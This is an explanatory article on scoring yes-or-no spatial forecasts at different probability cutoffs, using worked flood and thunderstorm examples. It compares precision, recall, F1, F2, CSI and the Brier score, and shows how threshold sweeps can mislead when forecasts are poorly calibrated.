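# Comparing yes-or-no spatial forecasts across probability cutoffs: precision, recall, F1, F2 and misleading threshold sweeps

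## Turning a probability map into a yes-or-no forecast

Forecasters of floods, wildfires, storms and species ranges often publish probability maps, which are grids where each cell carries the probability that an event will happen there during a stated period. Many users need a yes or no because they have to decide whether to act, such as whether to evacuate a valley. They choose a cutoff, also called the decision threshold, and treat every cell at or above it as "yes" and every other cell as "no". Different users have good reasons for different cutoffs. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, give the example of a city that cancels its New Year's Eve fireworks when the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. A crane operator might reasonably stop work at 10%.

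Researchers check forecasts against what happened, which meteorologists call verification, and use the results to rank models. A yes-or-no map's score depends on the cutoff as well as the model. Two models can contain the same information about where floods will happen and still get very different scores at a cutoff of 0.5, because one assigns lower probabilities to the same places. The terms needed to compare them fairly come from both meteorology and machine learning, which often use different words for the same quantity.

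### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

The grid below shows a made-up river valley of 20 cells. Each number is the forecast probability that the cell will flood in the coming week. The five cells in bold did flood.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | **0.30** | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.20 | **0.70** | **0.80** | **0.40** | 0.10 |
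| 4 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A cutoff of 0.5 turns cells C2, B3, C3 and C4 into "yes". Three of them flooded and C4 stayed dry. The other 16 cells become "no". Of these, B2 and D3 flooded and the remaining 14 stayed dry. Meteorologists put these counts in a contingency table, which machine-learning researchers call a confusion matrix. The abbreviations are the machine-learning ones, for true and false positives and negatives.

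| | Flooded | Stayed dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "yes" | 3 hits (TP) | 1 false alarm (FP) | 4 |
| Forecast "no" | 2 misses (FN) | 14 correct "no" cells (TN) | 16 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

Cell C4 is exactly at the cutoff, so the words "at or above" matter. Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, count a forecast as "yes" only when its probability is above the cutoff. Under their rule, C4 becomes a "no" and the valley's one false alarm disappears. The difference is negligible on a map with finely graded probabilities, but a forecaster who rounds to the nearest 10% can have many cells exactly at the cutoff.

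### Precision, recall and the scores that combine them

Every measure in the next table comes from those four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Valley map | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all cells | 0.25 | prevalence |
| Frequency bias | (TP + FP) / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | bias score |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.75 | success ratio |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.60 | hit rate, probability of detection |
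| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP) | 0.67 | Dice coefficient |
| F2 | 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP) | 0.63 | |
| Critical success index (CSI) | TP / (TP + FN + FP) | 0.50 | threat score, Jaccard index |

The base rate is the share of cells in which the event occurred. It doesn't depend on the forecast, so changing the cutoff doesn't affect it. Frequency bias is the number of "yes" forecasts divided by the number of events. Here it is 0.80, so the map had too few "yes" cells; a value above 1 would mean too many. *Forecast verification*, the online guide of the World Meteorological Organization's verification working group (JWGFVR), cautions that frequency bias compares only totals. Four "yes" cells in the wrong corner of the valley would also give 0.80.

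Precision is the share of "yes" forecasts that the event followed, and recall is the share of events that the map forecast. Either is easy to raise at the expense of the other. A forecaster who calls "yes" in all 20 cells has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25, the base rate. One who calls "yes" only in C3 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2. (A warning about names: the false alarm *ratio* is 1 minus precision, here 0.25. The false alarm *rate* is the share of dry cells that the map had as "yes", here 1 in 15, or 0.07.)

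Researchers therefore often merge precision and recall into one number, the F-score:

F = (1 + b²)TP / ((1 + b²)TP + b²FN + FP)

The number b sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With b = 1 the formula gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the smaller of the two and is zero if either is zero. *The Dice co‐efficient* (Jolliffe, 2016), a note that introduced F1 to meteorologists, describes it more simply as the number of hits divided by the average of the number of events and the number of "yes" forecasts. For the valley, that is 3 divided by 4.5.

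Setting b = 2 in the formula gives F2, which is usually described as counting recall twice as much as precision. The exact meaning comes from van Rijsbergen's (1979) chapter *Evaluation*, which is about searching collections of documents. In his formula, a small gain in recall is worth the same as an equal gain in precision when recall is b times precision (the chapter prints this ratio upside down). So for F2, an extra point of recall is worth more than an extra point of precision until recall reaches twice precision.

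When the F-score is written in terms of counts, b is squared, so each miss adds 4 to the denominator of F2, while each false alarm adds 1. If one more dry cell in the valley had been a "yes", F1 would drop from 0.67 to 0.60, and F2 from 0.63 to 0.60. If one more "no" cell had flooded instead, F1 would again drop to 0.60, but F2 would drop to 0.54.

Meteorologists more often report CSI, the number of hits divided by the number of cells where the event was forecast, happened, or both. Mbizvo and Larner (2024), in *F∗, an interpretable transformation of the F measure, equates to the critical success index*, trace it from a "ratio of verification" that G. K. Gilbert proposed for tornado forecasts in 1884 through ecology, a 1949 manuscript on rain forecasts and a 1958 IBM report. The latest rediscovery they list is by Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F∗: An Interpretable Transformation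 of the F-measure*, who wanted a version of F1 that was easier to explain.

CSI and F1 are two scales for the same thing:

F1 = 2CSI / (1 + CSI), and CSI = F1 / (2 − F1)

The conversion matters to anyone who reads across the two fields. JWGFVR's made-up year of rain forecasts has 82 hits, 23 misses and 38 false alarms, which gives a CSI of 0.57 and an F1 of 0.73. F1 is never lower than CSI and can be up to 0.17 higher.

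For any two yes-or-no maps, the one with the higher CSI also has the higher F1, but averaging the scores over several maps can rank models differently. For example, if model A has a CSI of 0.5 on each of two maps and model B has 0.2 on one and 0.82 on the other, model B has the higher average CSI (0.51 against 0.50), but model A has the higher average F1 (0.67 against 0.62). F2 can rank even two individual maps in the opposite order to CSI.

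### Why correct "no" cells stay out of the count

Unlike precision, recall, the F-scores and CSI, accuracy (the share of all cells that the forecast got right) includes TN, but it works badly for rare events. In the valley, accuracy is 17 out of 20, or 0.85, and a map with "no" everywhere would get 0.75. If the map also covered 980 cells of surrounding hills that had a flood probability of zero and stayed dry, accuracy would rise to 0.997, and the map with "no" everywhere would get 0.995. The forecast's other scores would not change.

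This is useful for maps because the number of correct "no" cells depends largely on where someone drew the border. Jolliffe notes more generally that correct rejections can be hard to define, or so numerous that they dominate most measures. Document search has the same problem, and *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) gives the case for F1 there: a search engine shouldn't score higher just because the collection holds millions of irrelevant documents that it correctly left out.

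Leaving out TN is not always right. Hand and colleagues note that in medical diagnosis, classifying healthy people correctly can matter as much as classifying sick people correctly. Similarly, an evacuation planner could care just as much about residents who correctly stayed at home. Scores that leave out TN still depend on the base rate. False alarms come from cells where nothing happened, so high precision is generally harder to maintain when events are rarer.

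### The cutoff and the event threshold

"Flooded" needs a definition too. A hydrologist might say that a cell floods when the river there exceeds its 100-year flow, which it has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year. That flow is the event threshold. It is separate from the cutoff, which is the probability at which we forecast a flood. Pic and colleagues call the event threshold the target threshold and the cutoff the decision threshold.

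Lowering the cutoff on the valley map from 0.5 to 0.3 turns three more cells into "yes" but doesn't change which five cells flooded. Raising the event threshold from the 100-year to the 500-year flow would change what counts as a flood. Fewer cells would count as flooded, the base rate would fall, and the forecaster would have to compute new probabilities, because the old ones were for the 100-year flow. Published graphs often label an axis "threshold" without saying which of the two is meant. On a plot of CSI for rain forecasts, the axis may show rainfall in millimetres, in which case the event changes along the curve, or probability cutoffs, in which case the event stays the same.

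An event threshold can be the same everywhere or vary from place to place. The Swiss weather service bases its heat warning levels on fixed daily mean temperatures, such as 25 °C on three consecutive days, but its rain warnings depend partly on how unusual the rain is locally. The cutoff can be a probability or another forecast value, such as a temperature. If a model predicts only temperature and is known to run cool, a forecaster might warn that a day will reach 30 °C whenever the model predicts 28 °C or more. Here, 30 °C is the event threshold and 28 °C is the cutoff.

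### Two ways to draw a threshold sweep

A threshold sweep repeats the count at many cutoffs. Researchers draw the results in two ways.

One option is to plot F1, or any other measure, on the vertical axis against the cutoff, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis. The valley map's F1 of 0.67 at a cutoff of 0.5 is one point on such a plot. Hand and colleagues plot several classifiers this way, and their F1 curves cross as the cutoff changes. For someone choosing a cutoff for one model, the plot shows the score at each cutoff. The cutoff that gives the best expected F1 also follows from a short derivation. When two models share the same axes, comparing their curves vertically compares them at equal cutoffs, which is fair only if a given probability means the same thing in both.

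The other is the precision–recall curve, which plots recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis, with one point for each cutoff. The valley map contributes a point at recall 0.60 and precision 0.75. As the cutoff falls, more cells become "yes", so recall rises or stays level. Precision tends to fall but can move either way, so real curves are often jagged. The curve does not show which cutoff produced each point. Van Rijsbergen solved this by writing the value of the control setting beside each point. Without such labels, a reader cannot tell when two models reach the same point at different cutoffs, such as 0.5 and 0.05.

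Meteorologists use the performance diagram, which is the precision–recall curve with its axes swapped, so success ratio (precision) is on the horizontal axis and probability of detection (recall) is on the vertical axis. A perfect forecast lies in the upper right corner of both. The diagram usually also shows lines of constant frequency bias and curves of constant CSI. Frequency bias equals recall divided by precision, so its lines are straight and start at the origin. CSI also follows from precision and recall alone (1/CSI = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1). The valley map, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60, lies on the line for a bias of 0.8 and the curve for a CSI of 0.5. The Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research (CAWCR) recommends improving a forecast along the 45-degree diagonal, which means increasing hits and reducing false alarms together without changing the bias.

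### Calibration and discrimination

A forecast is calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. A forecast that gives all 20 cells of the valley a probability of 0.25 is perfectly calibrated, since 5 of them flooded, but it is useless for deciding which cells to evacuate.

Discrimination is how well a forecast separates events from non-events, regardless of the probability values it assigns. Halving every probability in the original grid keeps the cells in the same order from most to least likely, so discrimination doesn't change, but the probabilities are now about half what they should be.

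The halved map's highest value is 0.40, so at a cutoff of 0.5 it has no "yes" cells and its recall is zero. At a cutoff of 0.25 it gives the same yes-or-no map that the original gave at 0.5. Its curve on a plot of F1 against the cutoff is therefore the original curve squeezed into the left half of the graph. Its precision–recall curve is identical to the original's, because that curve depends only on how the cells rank by probability.

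Verification specialists therefore check calibration and discrimination with separate tools. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) uses a reliability diagram for calibration, which plots how often the event happened against the forecast probability. A calibrated forecast lies on the diagonal, and one with probabilities that are too high lies below it. For discrimination, the paper uses the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate over all cutoffs. A single number that responds to both properties has to be computed from the probabilities themselves. Statisticians use proper scores for this, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe.

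## A worked example: one map scored at every cutoff

The river valley has only 20 cells, so one lucky cell can change its scores a lot. This example uses a larger made-up map of 10,000 cells. The event happens in 500 of them, a base rate of 5%, and the forecast is perfectly calibrated.

| Forecast probability | Cells | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 400 | 120 |
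| 0.15 | 1,000 | 150 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 50 |
| 0 | 5,800 | 0 |

No real forecast works out this neatly, but the exact counts remove chance variation, so any change in a score comes from the cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.8, only the top 100 cells are "yes". Lowering it to 0.5 adds the next 200, and still lower cutoffs add more.

| Cutoff | "Yes" cells | Hits | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
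| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.267 | 0.190 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.450 | 0.391 |
| 0.3 | 700 | 300 | 0.43 | 0.60 | **0.500** | 0.556 |
| 0.15 | 1,700 | 450 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.409 | **0.608** |
| 0.02 | 4,200 | 500 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.213 | 0.403 |

F1 is highest at a cutoff of 0.3 and F2 at 0.15. At 0.5, the default in a lot of software, F2 is only 0.391. A reader who saw only that number could easily think the forecast was poor, even though it scores 0.608 at a lower cutoff. A cutoff between two of the listed probabilities gives the same "yes" cells as the higher of the two, so 0.2 gives the same 700 cells as 0.3.

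### The rule for the best cutoff

The F-score is easier to work with after regrouping its denominator. Hits and misses together are the events, and hits and false alarms together are the "yes" cells, so

F = (1 + b²)TP / (b² × events + "yes" cells)

The forecast doesn't affect the number of events, so turning one more cell from "no" to "yes" adds exactly 1 to the denominator. If the cell has probability p, it adds (1 + b²)p to the numerator on average. The score rises if (1 + b²)p is greater than the current F, and falls if it is smaller.

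At a cutoff of 0.5, F1 is 360/800, or 0.45. Each cell at 0.3 adds 0.6 to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. Since 0.6 is more than 0.45, adding all 400 of these cells raises F1 to 600/1,200, or 0.5. Each cell at 0.15 adds only 0.3 to the numerator, so the next 1,000 cells lower F1 to 900/2,200, or 0.409.

The same step gives the general rule. Suppose a yes-or-no map has the best attainable score, F\*. If it left out a cell with a probability above F\*/(1 + b²), adding that cell would raise the score above F\*, which is impossible. If it included a cell below that value, removing the cell would raise the score, which is also impossible. So a calibrated cell should be "yes" when

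p ≥ F\*/(1 + b²)

The best cutoff is half the best score for F1 and a fifth of it for F2. No F-score is higher than 1, so the best cutoff is never above 0.5 for F1 or 0.2 for F2. On this map, the best F1 is 0.5, so the cutoff is 0.5/2 = 0.25, which includes the cells at 0.3 and excludes those at 0.15. The best F2 is 0.608, so the cutoff is 0.608/5 = 0.122, which also includes the cells at 0.15.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy proved the F1 case in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014), and Chzhen extended it to any b in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019). Chzhen's theorem appears to give a different answer, a cutoff equal to the best score itself, because he drops the factor (1 + b²) from F. His F1 therefore cannot exceed 0.5.

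The rule requires the best score, which is unknown until the best cutoff has been found. Chzhen's theorem also gives a way to find the cutoff directly. For F1, the best cutoff is the value t at which t times the expected number of events equals the total amount by which cell probabilities exceed t. With t = 0.25, the left side is 0.25 × 500 = 125. The cells at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 exceed 0.25 by a total of 55 + 50 + 20, which is also 125. For F2, the left side is multiplied by four. A forecaster with calibrated probabilities can solve this equation before any events occur, because the expected number of events is the sum of the probabilities.

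Meteorologists have had a version of this rule for CSI since a 1989 paper by Mason. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) says a forecaster should warn when the probability is above TP/(2TP + FN + FP). At the best cutoff on the map this is 300/1,200, which is again 0.25 because CSI and F1 rank maps identically.

The derivation puts average counts into the F1 formula. On a small map, the result can differ from the average of F1 over all possible outcomes. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012) proved in *Optimizing F-Measures* that the two converge as the number of cells grows. For small maps, they give a fast algorithm that assumes events in different cells are independent. The best "yes" cells are still the most likely ones, and the algorithm finds how many to include.

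### F1 and F2 do not fix the cost of a miss

Users who know how bad each type of error is can choose a cutoff without any F-score. If a miss causes a loss of c_m and a false alarm causes a loss of c_f, they should act when the probability is at least c_f/(c_f + c_m). *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) applies this rule to an example flood service, which warns of moderate flooding at a probability of 50%, severe flooding at 25% and extreme flooding at 20%. With these cutoffs, a miss counts as much as one, three and four false alarms respectively.

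The formula can also be used in reverse to find how an F-score weighs misses against false alarms. The best F1 cutoff on the map, 0.25, is right for someone who considers a miss three times as bad as a false alarm. The best F2 cutoff, 0.122, is right for someone who considers it 7.2 times as bad. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015) derived these weights directly in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, showing that maximising F is the same as minimising a weighted sum of errors in which each miss has weight 1 + b² − F\* and each false alarm has weight F\*.

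F1 weights precision and recall equally, but here it counts a miss as three false alarms. When only the cutoff moves, every new miss is also a lost hit, so the numerator of F1 falls too. In the valley, one extra miss lowered F1 exactly as much as one extra false alarm because the miss came from an extra flood and the number of hits stayed the same.

The costs contain F\*, so they depend on how good the forecast is.

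| Best score F\* | Best cutoff for F1 | Miss / false alarm cost (F1) | Best cutoff for F2 | Miss / false alarm cost (F2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.04 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 5.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 4 |

Two flood agencies that both tune their warnings to the best F1 can therefore adopt very different policies, even if the people they serve face the same losses, because the one with the worse model will warn at lower probabilities. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings* objects to the same effect in CSI. Forecasts further ahead usually have less skill, so maximising CSI means warning at lower probabilities the earlier the warning is issued. A public service may instead have good reasons to wait for more confidence before it warns unusually early.

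The rule gives its strangest results when a forecast contains no information. If all 10,000 cells had a probability of 0.05, forecasting "yes" everywhere would give the best F1, 0.095. Lipton and colleagues prove that "yes" everywhere is the best choice for such a forecast at any base rate, and they saw this happen in practice. They trained a model to tag biomedical articles with 26,853 index terms and chose a cutoff for each term to maximise the average F1 over terms. For some rare terms the model had learned almost nothing, so the best cutoffs were close to zero (0.0002 for "Platypus"). As a result, the model assigned several rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles.

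Under F1, the best decision for one cell also depends on the other cells. On the full map, cells at 0.15 are "no" at the best F1 cutoff. Suppose a different agency is responsible only for the part of the map where no cell is above 0.15. Its best F1 is 0.25 and its best cutoff is 0.125, so the same cells are now "yes", even though their probabilities have not changed.

False alarms can also be the worse error, and then F1 is even less suitable. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested models whose answers a system either acts on or sends to a person for review. For one model, Jev, the cutoff with the best F1 on Portuguese items accepted 97.2% of them, with 39 wrong acceptances and 14 needless reviews. If a wrong action is 100 times as bad as a review, the right cutoff is 0.99, but the best F1 cutoff for calibrated probabilities can't exceed 0.5.

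### The same ranking with different probabilities

So far, we have compared one calibrated forecast with itself at different cutoffs. Now suppose another model covers the same 10,000 cells and outputs the square root of each probability. The cells at 0.8 get 0.89, those at 0.5 get 0.71, those at 0.3 get 0.55, those at 0.15 get 0.39, those at 0.02 get 0.14, and those at zero stay at zero.

The square-root map ranks the cells in the same order as the calibrated map, so the two have the same precision–recall curve, the same ROC curve and the same best F1 of 0.5. Ye and colleagues prove more generally that any score that ranks cells in the same order as their true probabilities can reach the best possible F. But the square-root map's probabilities are much too high, adding up to 1,191 events when only 500 happen.

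The next table gives the F1 of both maps at nine evenly spaced cutoffs, as in a typical threshold sweep. The last two columns show the total loss for a user for whom that cutoff, c, is the right one, counting c for each false alarm and 1 − c for each miss.

| Cutoff | "Yes" cells, calibrated | "Yes" cells, square root | F1, calibrated | F1, square root | Cost, calibrated | Cost, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
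| 0.1 | 1,700 | 4,200 | **0.409** | 0.213 | 170 | 370 |
| 0.2 | 700 | 1,700 | **0.500** | 0.409 | 240 | 290 |
| 0.3 | 700 | 1,700 | **0.500** | 0.409 | 260 | 410 |
| 0.4 | 300 | 700 | 0.450 | **0.500** | 240 | 280 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 700 | 0.450 | **0.500** | 220 | 300 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 300 | 0.267 | **0.450** | 180 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 300 | 0.267 | **0.450** | 140 | 180 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 100 | 100 |
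| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Mean | | | 0.345 | **0.355** | 178 | 242 |

The square-root map has a higher F1 than the calibrated map at cutoffs from 0.4 to 0.7, a lower F1 from 0.1 to 0.3, and a higher mean F1. Plotted against the cutoff, the two F1 curves would cross between 0.3 and 0.4. Both maps contain the same information about where events will happen, so the crossing is not a reason to recommend one for low cutoffs and the other for high ones. The maps differ only in their probabilities, and the square-root map's are worse. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0), is 0.045, against 0.033 for the calibrated map. Lower is better, and the square-root map scores only slightly better than a forecast of 5% everywhere, which would get 0.0475.

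The cost columns show that users would be worse off too, because at every cutoff where the square-root map has the higher F1, it also has the higher cost for a user who acts at that cutoff. At 0.6, for instance, its F1 is 0.450 against 0.267, but its errors cost 200 instead of 180. Someone who acts only at 60% or above considers false alarms worse than misses, and the square-root map gives that person 120 false alarms instead of 20. It also gives 100 more hits, but those count for much more in F1 than they do for this user.

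The curves cross because a cutoff of 0.5 corresponds to different true probabilities on the two maps. On the calibrated map it selects the 300 cells with a true probability of at least 0.5, and on the square-root map it selects the 700 cells with a true probability of at least 0.25. The maps are therefore at different operating points (combinations of precision and recall), so the comparison mostly reflects how many cells each map warns. Loveday and colleagues warn that CSI can mislead in the same way when it is used to judge overall performance.

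In *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms* (2018), Hand and Christen called this kind of plot "fundamentally misleading" and its crossing points meaningless. They worked on record linkage, where a program applies a cutoff to a similarity score to decide whether two database entries describe the same person or thing. They recommended comparing methods when each makes the same number of "yes" forecasts. One of their tests used 1,295 records of 112 machine-learning publications and four ways of weighting similarities in author, title, venue and year. Plotted against the cutoff, two of the F1 curves crossed at a similarity of about 0.7. When they replotted the curves so that methods with equal numbers of "yes" forecasts lined up, one weighting was best over a wide range and another was never best.

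This remedy works on the constructed maps, which both have an F1 of 0.5 at 700 "yes" cells and 0.45 at 300. When maps have equal numbers of "yes" cells, precision, recall, F1 and F2 all rank them by hits alone, so the relative weight of precision and recall doesn't affect the ranking. However, the comparison can no longer detect bad calibration. That is fine if each user will tune a cutoff on past data anyway, but not if people will take a probability of 0.5 at face value.

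Hand and Christen also object to F1 on more theoretical grounds. F1 can be written as an ordinary weighted average of recall and precision, with a weight on recall equal to the number of events divided by the number of events plus "yes" cells. On the calibrated map, that weight falls from 0.83 at a cutoff of 0.8 to 0.11 at 0.02. They argue that the importance of recall should depend on the problem and not on the method under test. A defender of F1 could reply that its weights are always equal when it is written as a harmonic mean, and that the weighted average is only a rearrangement of the same formula. The implied cost of a miss is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on how the formula is written.

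The half-F1 rule also fails on the square-root map. Half the best F1 is still 0.25, but a cutoff of 0.25 gives this map 1,700 "yes" cells and an F1 of 0.409. The right cutoff is 0.5, the square root of 0.25. The same problem occurs with real models, to a lesser degree. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) used expected F1 to decide how many documents to keep from ranked search results. Jev's original probabilities were too high, so the rule kept too many documents, 28.6 on average. After calibration it kept 26.1, and F1 rose from 0.618 to 0.638, compared with 0.630 for a tuned cutoff and 0.506 for always keeping ten documents. Calibration improved F1 for all seven models, though a tuned cutoff still did better than the rule for two of them.

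### Averaging F1 over cutoffs

Researchers who don't want to pick one cutoff sometimes report the mean of F1 over many. On the constructed maps, this mean is slightly higher for the forecast with the worse probabilities (0.355 versus 0.345), though there is no reason to rank that forecast higher.

Averaging over cutoffs can be sound, depending on how the average links each cutoff to a user. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) shows what several common scores measure under different assumptions about that link. If users' costs vary evenly and each user sets the cutoff to match, the average loss is the Brier score. If cutoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 without regard to anyone's costs, the average loss is the mean absolute error. Mean absolute error is a poor basis for comparing forecasts because it is lower for a map with a probability of zero everywhere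 (0.050) than for the calibrated map (0.065).

Mean F1 has the same weakness. A user with a cutoff of 0.7 would give false alarms much more weight than F1 does, but the map's F1 score at 0.7 doesn't reflect this. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, discuss the broader criticism that an average of F1 values has no clear meaning because F1, unlike precision or recall, doesn't estimate a probability. This is true but seems less serious, since an average can be useful without being a probability if it ranks forecasts sensibly.

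The way cutoffs are chosen can change which of two real models performs better. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared a naive Bayes model with a decision tree on one data set. The naive Bayes model had the better area under the ROC curve (AUC), 0.79 against 0.67, but the worse Brier score, 0.33 against 0.24. With a fixed cutoff of 0.5, its average loss was 0.51 and the tree's was 0.375. The tree also had the lower loss, 0.231 against 0.328, when each user set the cutoff to match their costs. The naive Bayes model had the lower loss, 0.188 against 0.248, when the users' costs determined what share of cases would be "yes". It ranked cases better, but its probabilities were not good enough to use without adjustment.

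Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, explains the disagreement between AUC and the Brier score by showing that both can be built from averages of recall minus the false alarm rate over all cutoffs. AUC gives equal weight to acting on the top 10% of cases, the top 20% and so on, so only the ranking matters. AUC is 0.94 for both constructed maps. The Brier score gives equal weight to acting on every case with a true probability above 10%, above 20% and so on, then adds a penalty for probabilities that differ from the true ones. The ranking part is the same for both maps, so the 0.013 gap between their Brier scores comes entirely from the penalty.

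The Brier score is also, up to a factor of two, the cost from the table's last two columns, averaged over all cutoffs from 0 to 1 instead of the nine in the table. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, recommend it when decisions are independent of each other and the right cutoff is uncertain. But it gives a cutoff of 0.9 as much weight as one of 0.1, and perhaps no one would wait for a 90% probability before acting on a flood forecast. Medical statisticians have made the same complaint about decisions such as biopsies, where only cutoffs of about 5% to 20% are relevant. Flores and colleagues therefore offer a version that averages only over a plausible range. Between 0.05 and 0.2, the average cost is 192 on the calibrated map and 315 on the square-root map, a larger relative gap than over the full range.

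### Why a flat F1 curve can mislead

A model whose F1 stays high across a wide range of cutoffs looks robust, since choosing a slightly wrong cutoff lowers F1 only a little. Chzhen's paper includes a formula for this loss on a calibrated map. Each cell on the wrong side of the best cutoff contributes the distance between its probability and that cutoff. The loss in F1 is twice the sum of these distances, divided by the number of events plus the number of "yes" cells. Lowering the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.15 puts 1,000 cells on the wrong side, each 0.1 from the best cutoff of 0.25. The loss is therefore 2 × 100/2,200, or 0.09, which is the drop from 0.500 to 0.409.

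So F1 falls only when the cutoff passes the probabilities of some cells. The curve is flat across any range of probabilities that contains no cells, and a model can have such a gap just because of how it assigns probabilities. Suppose a third model ranks the cells in the same order again but assigns 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90 to the top three groups, and 0.05, 0.01 and 0 to the rest. At every cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9 it has the same 700 "yes" cells and an F1 of 0.5, so its curve is flat. Its mean F1 is the highest any model with this ranking can get. Its Brier score is 0.052, which is worse than a forecast of 5% everywhere.

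If the event were a thunderstorm, the crane operator might stop work at 10% and the city might cancel its fireworks at 60%. On the calibrated map, the operator would stop in 1,700 cells, which include 450 of the 500 storms, and the city would cancel in 100 cells, 80 of which would have storms. The flat-curve model would give both of them the same 700 cells. The operator would stop for only 300 of the storms, and the city would cancel in 400 cells that stay dry.

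## Thunderstorm probabilities in Australia: what the best F1 leaves out

In the summer of 2022–23, the Australian Bureau of Meteorology had three sources of thunderstorm probabilities and wanted to know which was best. Loveday and colleagues at the Bureau found that the ranking of two of them depended on the cutoff. They also found that the usual method, choosing the source with the highest CSI, ignores whether the probabilities are right.

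Each forecast gives the probability of at least one lightning strike within 10 km of the centre of each grid cell during a 24-hour period that starts around midnight. The cells are about 6 km apart, and the forecasts reach one to seven days ahead. A network of ground sensors records the lightning. Most of the study covers the tropical seas north of Australia, where the Bureau's older automated probabilities were much too high.

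| Forecast | How the Bureau makes it |
|---|---|
| AutoFcst | Automatically, by combining many weather simulations with past lightning records |
| CalTS-New | With a research version of the same lightning system that calibrates its probabilities differently, run afterwards for the same summer |
| Official | By hand: meteorologists start from AutoFcst and edit it for the Bureau's website and app |

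A specialist team also issues a daily outlook for emergency services, with three categories instead of probabilities: "nil thunderstorm", "thunderstorms possible" (from 10%) and "thunderstorms likely" (from 30%).

### The same best CSI from very different probabilities

Loveday and colleagues cite eleven papers from 2017 to 2023 that use performance diagrams to verify probability forecasts of storms or snow. Researchers who compare systems with these diagrams most often choose the one whose curve reaches the highest CSI, and therefore the highest F1. They can also compare the area under the precision–recall curve. Both methods ignore calibration, because the curve depends only on how a system ranks the cells.

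A simulation shows how much this can hide. The researchers drew true probabilities between 0 and 0.5, most of them low, with an average of 12.5%, and used each as the chance that an event would happen. Four imaginary systems forecast the same events. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs of 100,000 cases each, and the F1 column is calculated from the CSI.

| System | What it reports | Highest CSI | Highest F1 | Area under precision–recall curve | Mean Brier score |
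|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | The true probability | 0.214 | 0.353 | 0.275 | 0.100 |
| Under | Half the true probability | 0.214 | 0.353 | 0.275 | 0.106 |
| Over | Twice the true probability | 0.214 | 0.353 | 0.275 | 0.125 |
| Jitter | The true probability plus random noise | 0.178 | 0.302 | 0.224 | 0.108 |

Ideal, Under and Over tie for the highest CSI because they rank the cases identically. Ideal reaches it at a cutoff of about 0.18, Under at 0.09 and Over at 0.35. Their Brier scores (lower is better) differ. A constant forecast of 12.5%, which gives no information about individual cases, would score 0.109, which is better than Over's score.

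Over and Jitter are harder to rank. Someone with a few years of past forecasts could work out that halving Over's probabilities gives the Ideal forecast, but nobody can remove the noise from Jitter. However, people who check the chance of a storm on their phones don't recalibrate it, so Jitter is usually the better forecast for them.

### Why a fixed cutoff invites hedging

An evaluator could instead score every system at the same cutoff, such as 30%. Calibration then matters, but forecasters can improve their expected CSI by reporting probabilities they don't believe, which meteorologists call hedging.

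The best-cutoff rule from the worked example also applies one forecast at a time. Loveday and colleagues show that a forecaster gets the best expected CSI by forecasting "yes" for the next cell when its probability p satisfies

p ≥ CSI/(1 + CSI)

where CSI is the score so far. The right-hand side is again half of F1, and the evaluator's cutoff of 30% appears nowhere in it. If the CSI so far is 0.25, the forecaster does best with a "yes" at any probability of 20% or more. A forecaster who believes 22% should therefore write 30%. If the evaluator's cutoff were 10%, a forecaster who believes 15% should write something below 10%.

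Proper scores such as the Brier score remove this temptation. For a forecaster who believes p but reports x, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when x = p.

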